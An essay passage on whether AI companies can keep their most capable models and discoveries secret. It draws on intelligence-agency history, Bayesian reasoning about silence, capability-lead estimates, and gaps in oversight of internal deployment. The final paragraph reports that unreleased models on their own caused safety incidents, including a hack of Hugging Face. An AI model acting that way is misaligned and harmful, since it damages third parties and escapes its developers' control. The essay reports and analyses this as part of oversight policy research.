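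A company can also lose a secret when employees change jobs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observed that AI companies had become reluctant to share even basic details of their models, so better training methods now spread mainly through people moving between companies. Still, leaks aren't inevitable. Some quantitative trading firms keep their advantage even though they apparently depend on methods that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour.

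The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a secret *defectible* if insiders lose little and gain a lot by revealing it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* applies his idea to Edward Snowden, who faced a severe penalty but stood to gain even more by speaking out. Company secrets look more defectible than the NSA's, because the penalties for revealing them are lighter. Trade secret law is the default protection for algorithms, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law covers information that is valuable because it isn't generally known and that its owner takes reasonable precautions to protect. It does not stop a rival from making the same discovery independently.

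It is unclear how well such laws would stop a determined thief. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) listed this as an open research question and suggested classification and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents for stronger measures. The NSA's proposal to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research would move part of the industry toward such measures.

### The pull of money

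Perhaps the largest difference between GCHQ and an AI company is that the company gives up revenue by hiding its best model, whereas GCHQ lost none by keeping public-key cryptography secret.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. They asked whether companies would release models that could contribute to AI research itself. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. The rest thought it would depend on things like the company and the government. (The sample may not be typical, since 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.)

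Researchers who expected a release most often mentioned financial pressure. A startup founder said that the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors that their revenue is growing. Those who expected secrecy mentioned competition and scarce computing power, because a company that sells access to an automated researcher helps its rivals and uses up chips that could run the same researcher for its own benefit. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries.

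Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, made the fullest case that AI companies will keep their most capable models secret. At the time, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release the model for months. They argued that the better a model gets at research, the more a company gains by keeping it internal, so the gap between internal and public models could widen and some important models might never be released. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney named AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas where internal models might be furthest ahead.

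Their prediction looks more plausible now than it did in 2025, because employees at two leading companies are openly debating whether to release their best models at all. The financial objection is also weaker than it appears. A company can train a large model, use it to produce a cheaper, weaker one, and sell that, earning money from its research without revealing everything the large model can do.

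Still, a company that needs investors has to convince them that it is ahead, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would do that very well. Announcing a dangerous weakness in encryption would not bring a comparable reward. Financial pressure therefore encourages companies to disclose impressive, harmless results much more than dangerous ones.

### A secret that is hard to rebuild and easy to copy

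Training a leading model takes data centers, specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Outsiders can see most of this and estimate what a company might be able to build, much as reporters estimated the number of F-117s. But discoveries made with a trained model can cost very little. Finding the HAWK attack took about $100,000 of model use, which nobody could spot from outside a data center.

Public cryptography research is also far stronger than it was in 1974, when hardly anyone outside government was working on ciphers like DES. Competing AI companies can also rediscover what others have found. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, separately found encryption weaknesses within months of each other.

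Building an equivalent of a rival's AI model takes money, chips and skilled engineers, much as matching a lead in stealth aircraft took money and engineering skill. But a trained model is a file of numbers, so a thief with enough chips can run a stolen copy right away, whereas the wreckage of the F-117 in Serbia didn't give anyone a working aircraft. A lead in AI models can therefore last as long as an engineering lead, but theft can end it as suddenly as a lead in mathematics can end.

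Theft is a realistic possibility. Delaney and Acharya cited a 2023 break-in at OpenAI, in which a hacker got into internal communications and learned how the company's researchers designed models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. RAND, a research organization, has defined five levels of security for AI developers. The highest is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers, and Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level two.

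Overall, AI companies would find it hard to hide that they have powerful models. They could much more easily hide a particular discovery that few employees know about, that would earn nothing if published, and that the government wants kept secret. The comparison with the agencies is therefore good for such discoveries but poor for models in general.

### What a year of silence shows

How much outsiders can infer from silence depends on how likely they would be to see signs of a capability if a company had it. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that some company has a certain capability. In 100 such cases, a company would have it in 50.

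If the capability would become visible within a year with probability 0.3, it shows up in 15 of those 50 cases and stays hidden in 35. The other 50 cases, in which nobody has it, are all silent. After a year of silence, the probability that someone has it is therefore

35 / (35 + 50) ≈ 41 percent

If the capability would become visible with probability 0.9, only 5 of the 50 stay hidden, and the answer is 5/55, or about 9 percent. In general, with a starting probability *p* and a chance *d* of becoming visible, the probability after silence is

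p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Starting probability | After a silent year, if d = 0.3 | After a silent year, if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7 percent | 1 percent |
| 50 percent | 41 percent | 9 percent |
| 80 percent | 74 percent | 29 percent |

So the argument from precedent reaches the right conclusion only for capabilities that are easy to hide. A new method of attacking encryption has a low *d* because its owner can use it without anyone noticing. A model that could do most office work has a high *d* because a company would find it very hard not to sell it or at least mention it to investors.

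In this calculation, silence never rules a secret out, but it always lowers the probability, even if only a little. Someone who starts at 10 percent ends at 7. This answers the obvious objection that the reasoning would let people believe in almost anything. Anyone who is confident afterward that a hidden capability exists must have had other reasons, such as a rapid trend in public models or reports from insiders.

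More years of silence may add little evidence that a company has no hidden capability. If the chance of exposure is 0.3 every year, regardless of earlier years, the probability that the company is hiding a capability falls from 41 percent after one silent year to 33 after two and 26 after three. But suppose that 30 percent of companies are careless and always reveal the capability within a year, while the other 70 percent are careful, as GCHQ clearly was, and never reveal it. The first silent year then rules out a careless company with a hidden capability, and later years add no evidence, so the probability stays at 41 percent.

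Silence can be evidence of a secret if outsiders had good reason to expect news. In November 2026 Cook noticed that cryptography was missing from the areas in which AI was producing new mathematics. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that companies would publish nothing on the subject if they had nothing to hide, and an 80 percent chance if they did. Starting from even odds, the silence raises the probability of a secret to 62 percent. These figures are invented, but the companies did turn out to be keeping discoveries secret.

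### Leads measured in months

None of the evidence so far suggests that AI companies are years ahead of each other. But as Patel pointed out, a few months can cover a large difference in ability when progress is fast. If some measure of ability doubles at regular intervals, a lead multiplies it by

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Six-month lead | Three-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 times | 4,096 times |
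| 8 months | 1.7 times | 23 times |
| 3 years | 1.1 times | 2 times |

A company six months ahead in a field that doubles every three months has a lead of two doublings, which is larger than the one-doubling lead of an agency three years ahead in a field that doubles every three years.

The eight-month row is a real estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI measures cybersecurity tasks by how long they take a human expert. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of task a model could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every eight months or faster, rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. However, a task four times as long is not necessarily four times as important, and some abilities don't grow smoothly. For example, a model either can or can't find a weakness in a cipher,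 so even a lead of a few weeks could matter.

Outsiders have only rough figures for the gap between internal and public models. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in 2026, and OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders have better data on how far *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the leading public models. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, put the best of them 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity.

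Six weeks of internal use brings the total to about eight months from a company's first use of a model to a version that anyone can run. That is one doubling at AISI's rate, or a more than sixfold increase if the doubling time is three months.

Other estimates of the gap range from four to ten months. Epoch AI found an average of four months across all kinds of ability in the first part of 2026. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Yet *How far behind are open models* found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, and that it was 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen, which might explain the difference. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspected this of Kimi K3,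 a strong Chinese model, though he co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Kimi's developer. If the private tests are more accurate, the usual figures understate the gap.

All these figures measure how fast others catch up with models they can use. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating cycle in which a leading company makes an advance and deploys it widely, and other developers then work out what it did and copy it. Rivals can also train their own models on a public model's answers. Neither is possible with a model that stays inside the company. A hidden model might therefore keep its lead longer than eight months, unless somebody steals it or a rival independently develops one as capable.

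### Secret government models

Some people outside the AI industry suspect that the US government has better models than the companies do. That would fit the pattern of the 1960s, when the American military had the most advanced electronics and the NSA was well ahead in cryptography.

But codebreaking was the NSA's central job, and the discoveries that put it ahead needed mathematicians more than machines. A leading AI model requires enormous data centers, chips that very few factories can make, and researchers whom AI companies pay extremely well. A secret government project on that scale would probably leave traces in budgets, chip orders, electricity demand and the careers of well-known scientists. None have appeared, which is strong evidence against such a project. Someone who initially saw a 10 percent chance that one existed, and a 90 percent chance that it would become visible within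 a year if it did, should lower the first estimate to about 1 percent after a year without traces.

A more limited version of the claim is quite plausible. The government may have specialized models for signals intelligence or codebreaking, or may have combined a company's model with classified data and tools. Many military technologies are made this way, with a few secret steps at the end of a mostly open industrial process. VandeHei's report that the NSA examines unreleased models closely suggests that officials can use models the public can't. The government may therefore have access to secret models, as some people believe, but ones that companies made.

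The encryption discoveries of 2026 offer a little more evidence. If the NSA had much better models of its own, it would probably have found the same weaknesses earlier and had time to prepare. But it could have known already and said nothing until the companies' discoveries forced it to act.

### Kantrowitz's case for openness

Even a company that can hide a capability may lose by doing so. Kantrowitz, a physicist who had chaired a large research laboratory, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy makes military research worse over a long peacetime rivalry.

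He thought progress depends on trying unexpected ideas and correcting errors, and that secrecy interferes with both. An outsider with a strange idea usually has to win support elsewhere before an established organization will listen, which is difficult if the subject is secret. Some errors are "cherished", meaning that powerful people would lose money or prestige if anyone corrected them. Critics can attack such errors in a journal, but in a secret project the side with more political power tends to win.

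Kantrowitz also expected the damage to grow as employees saw colleagues use secrecy to hide failures and win promotion, and started doing the same. Because this behavior takes time to spread, he thought a new organization staffed by people from open science could work well in secret for a while. This was his explanation for the success of secret research in the Second World War.

Kantrowitz's main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defense program. He wanted open research into how an enemy might defeat it, and he used cryptography to show what such research could reveal. Inman had objected to open research partly because it would show foreign governments that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz pointed out that those governments had secret agencies of their own, yet the NSA expected them to miss things that a handful of mathematicians working openly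 would find. The NSA might be missing such things too.

Some of the history supports Kantrowitz. GCHQ apparently missed digital signatures, and Williamson doubted his own method partly because he had too few people to ask about it. But Kantrowitz wrote a year before Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, and IBM's long lead in that technique turned out to be strong evidence against him.

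*Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a review, also objects that private companies routinely develop products in secret without failing in the way Kantrowitz predicted for governments. A commenter on the review added that the NSA and the big defense contractors did not seem dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s, despite thirty more years of secrecy. He accepted that secrecy does harm but saw no sign that the harm keeps growing, and a steady level of harm may be worth accepting. His doubts seem justified, since Kantrowitz offered few examples.

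The objection about private companies is weaker than it seems, at least for AI. Kantrowitz worried about work subject to neither public scrutiny nor "free marketplace control". A company that develops a product in secret still has to sell it, and customers then find its faults. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that AI companies often make real improvements once problems with a public model become visible, and that this cannot happen with a model used only internally. A company that keeps its best models to itself is therefore closer to the secret projects Kantrowitz described.

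His argument has a different weakness when applied to AI. He said the damage from secrecy takes time to spread through an organization, and he allowed that secrecy can work well in the short run. If a six-month lead is enough to matter, a company could gain everything it wanted from secrecy before the damage appeared.

### The time left to respond

When a company's model becomes able to do something dangerous, outsiders have until that ability spreads to prepare. AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for cybersecurity, because developers can monitor and restrict a closed model but can't control one that people have downloaded.

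On the rough estimate that an open-weight equivalent appears eight months after a model's first internal use, defenders have eight months to prepare if the company warns them on the first day. They have about six and a half months if they first learn of the danger when the company releases the model six weeks later, and four months if the company conceals the danger for four months. If the company never discloses it, their first warning may be the open-weight model itself.

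This assumes that concealment does nothing to slow the company's rivals. If rivals can only catch up by studying the released model, hiding it for four extra months also delays them by four months, and defenders lose no time. If rivals are developing the capability independently, each month of concealment leaves defenders with one month less to prepare. SemiAnalysis' account of copying supports the first possibility. The separate encryption discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support the second, as do a few researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues, who doubted that any company could keep a lead. Which possibility applies probably varies by capability, and a company cannot be sure in advance.

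A company can tell a limited group about a new model before telling the public. Delaney and Acharya suggested using the period before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. This would give defenders more time than an immediate public release. But it depends on the company recognizing the danger and choosing the right people to tell, and it leaves out everyone else, as the secrecy around differential cryptanalysis left out the designers of FEAL.

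Most proposals for outside review are tied to public release. Clark reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wants companies to share models with a new standards body up to 30 days before release. Under that plan, a model that a company never releases would never be reviewed. Laws in California and New York and a European code of practice do cover some internal use, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* found that these rules leave the line between "research" and "deployment" vague enough for companies to avoid some of the obligations. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) proposed that developers report what their internal models can do, how they use them, what safeguards they have and who is in charge. Developers could give the more sensitive parts to regulators in private.

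Sometimes the harm comes from the internal model itself, leaving no time to respond. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that thieves could steal a model or employees could misuse it before the public knew it existed. The models can also cause harm on their own. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.
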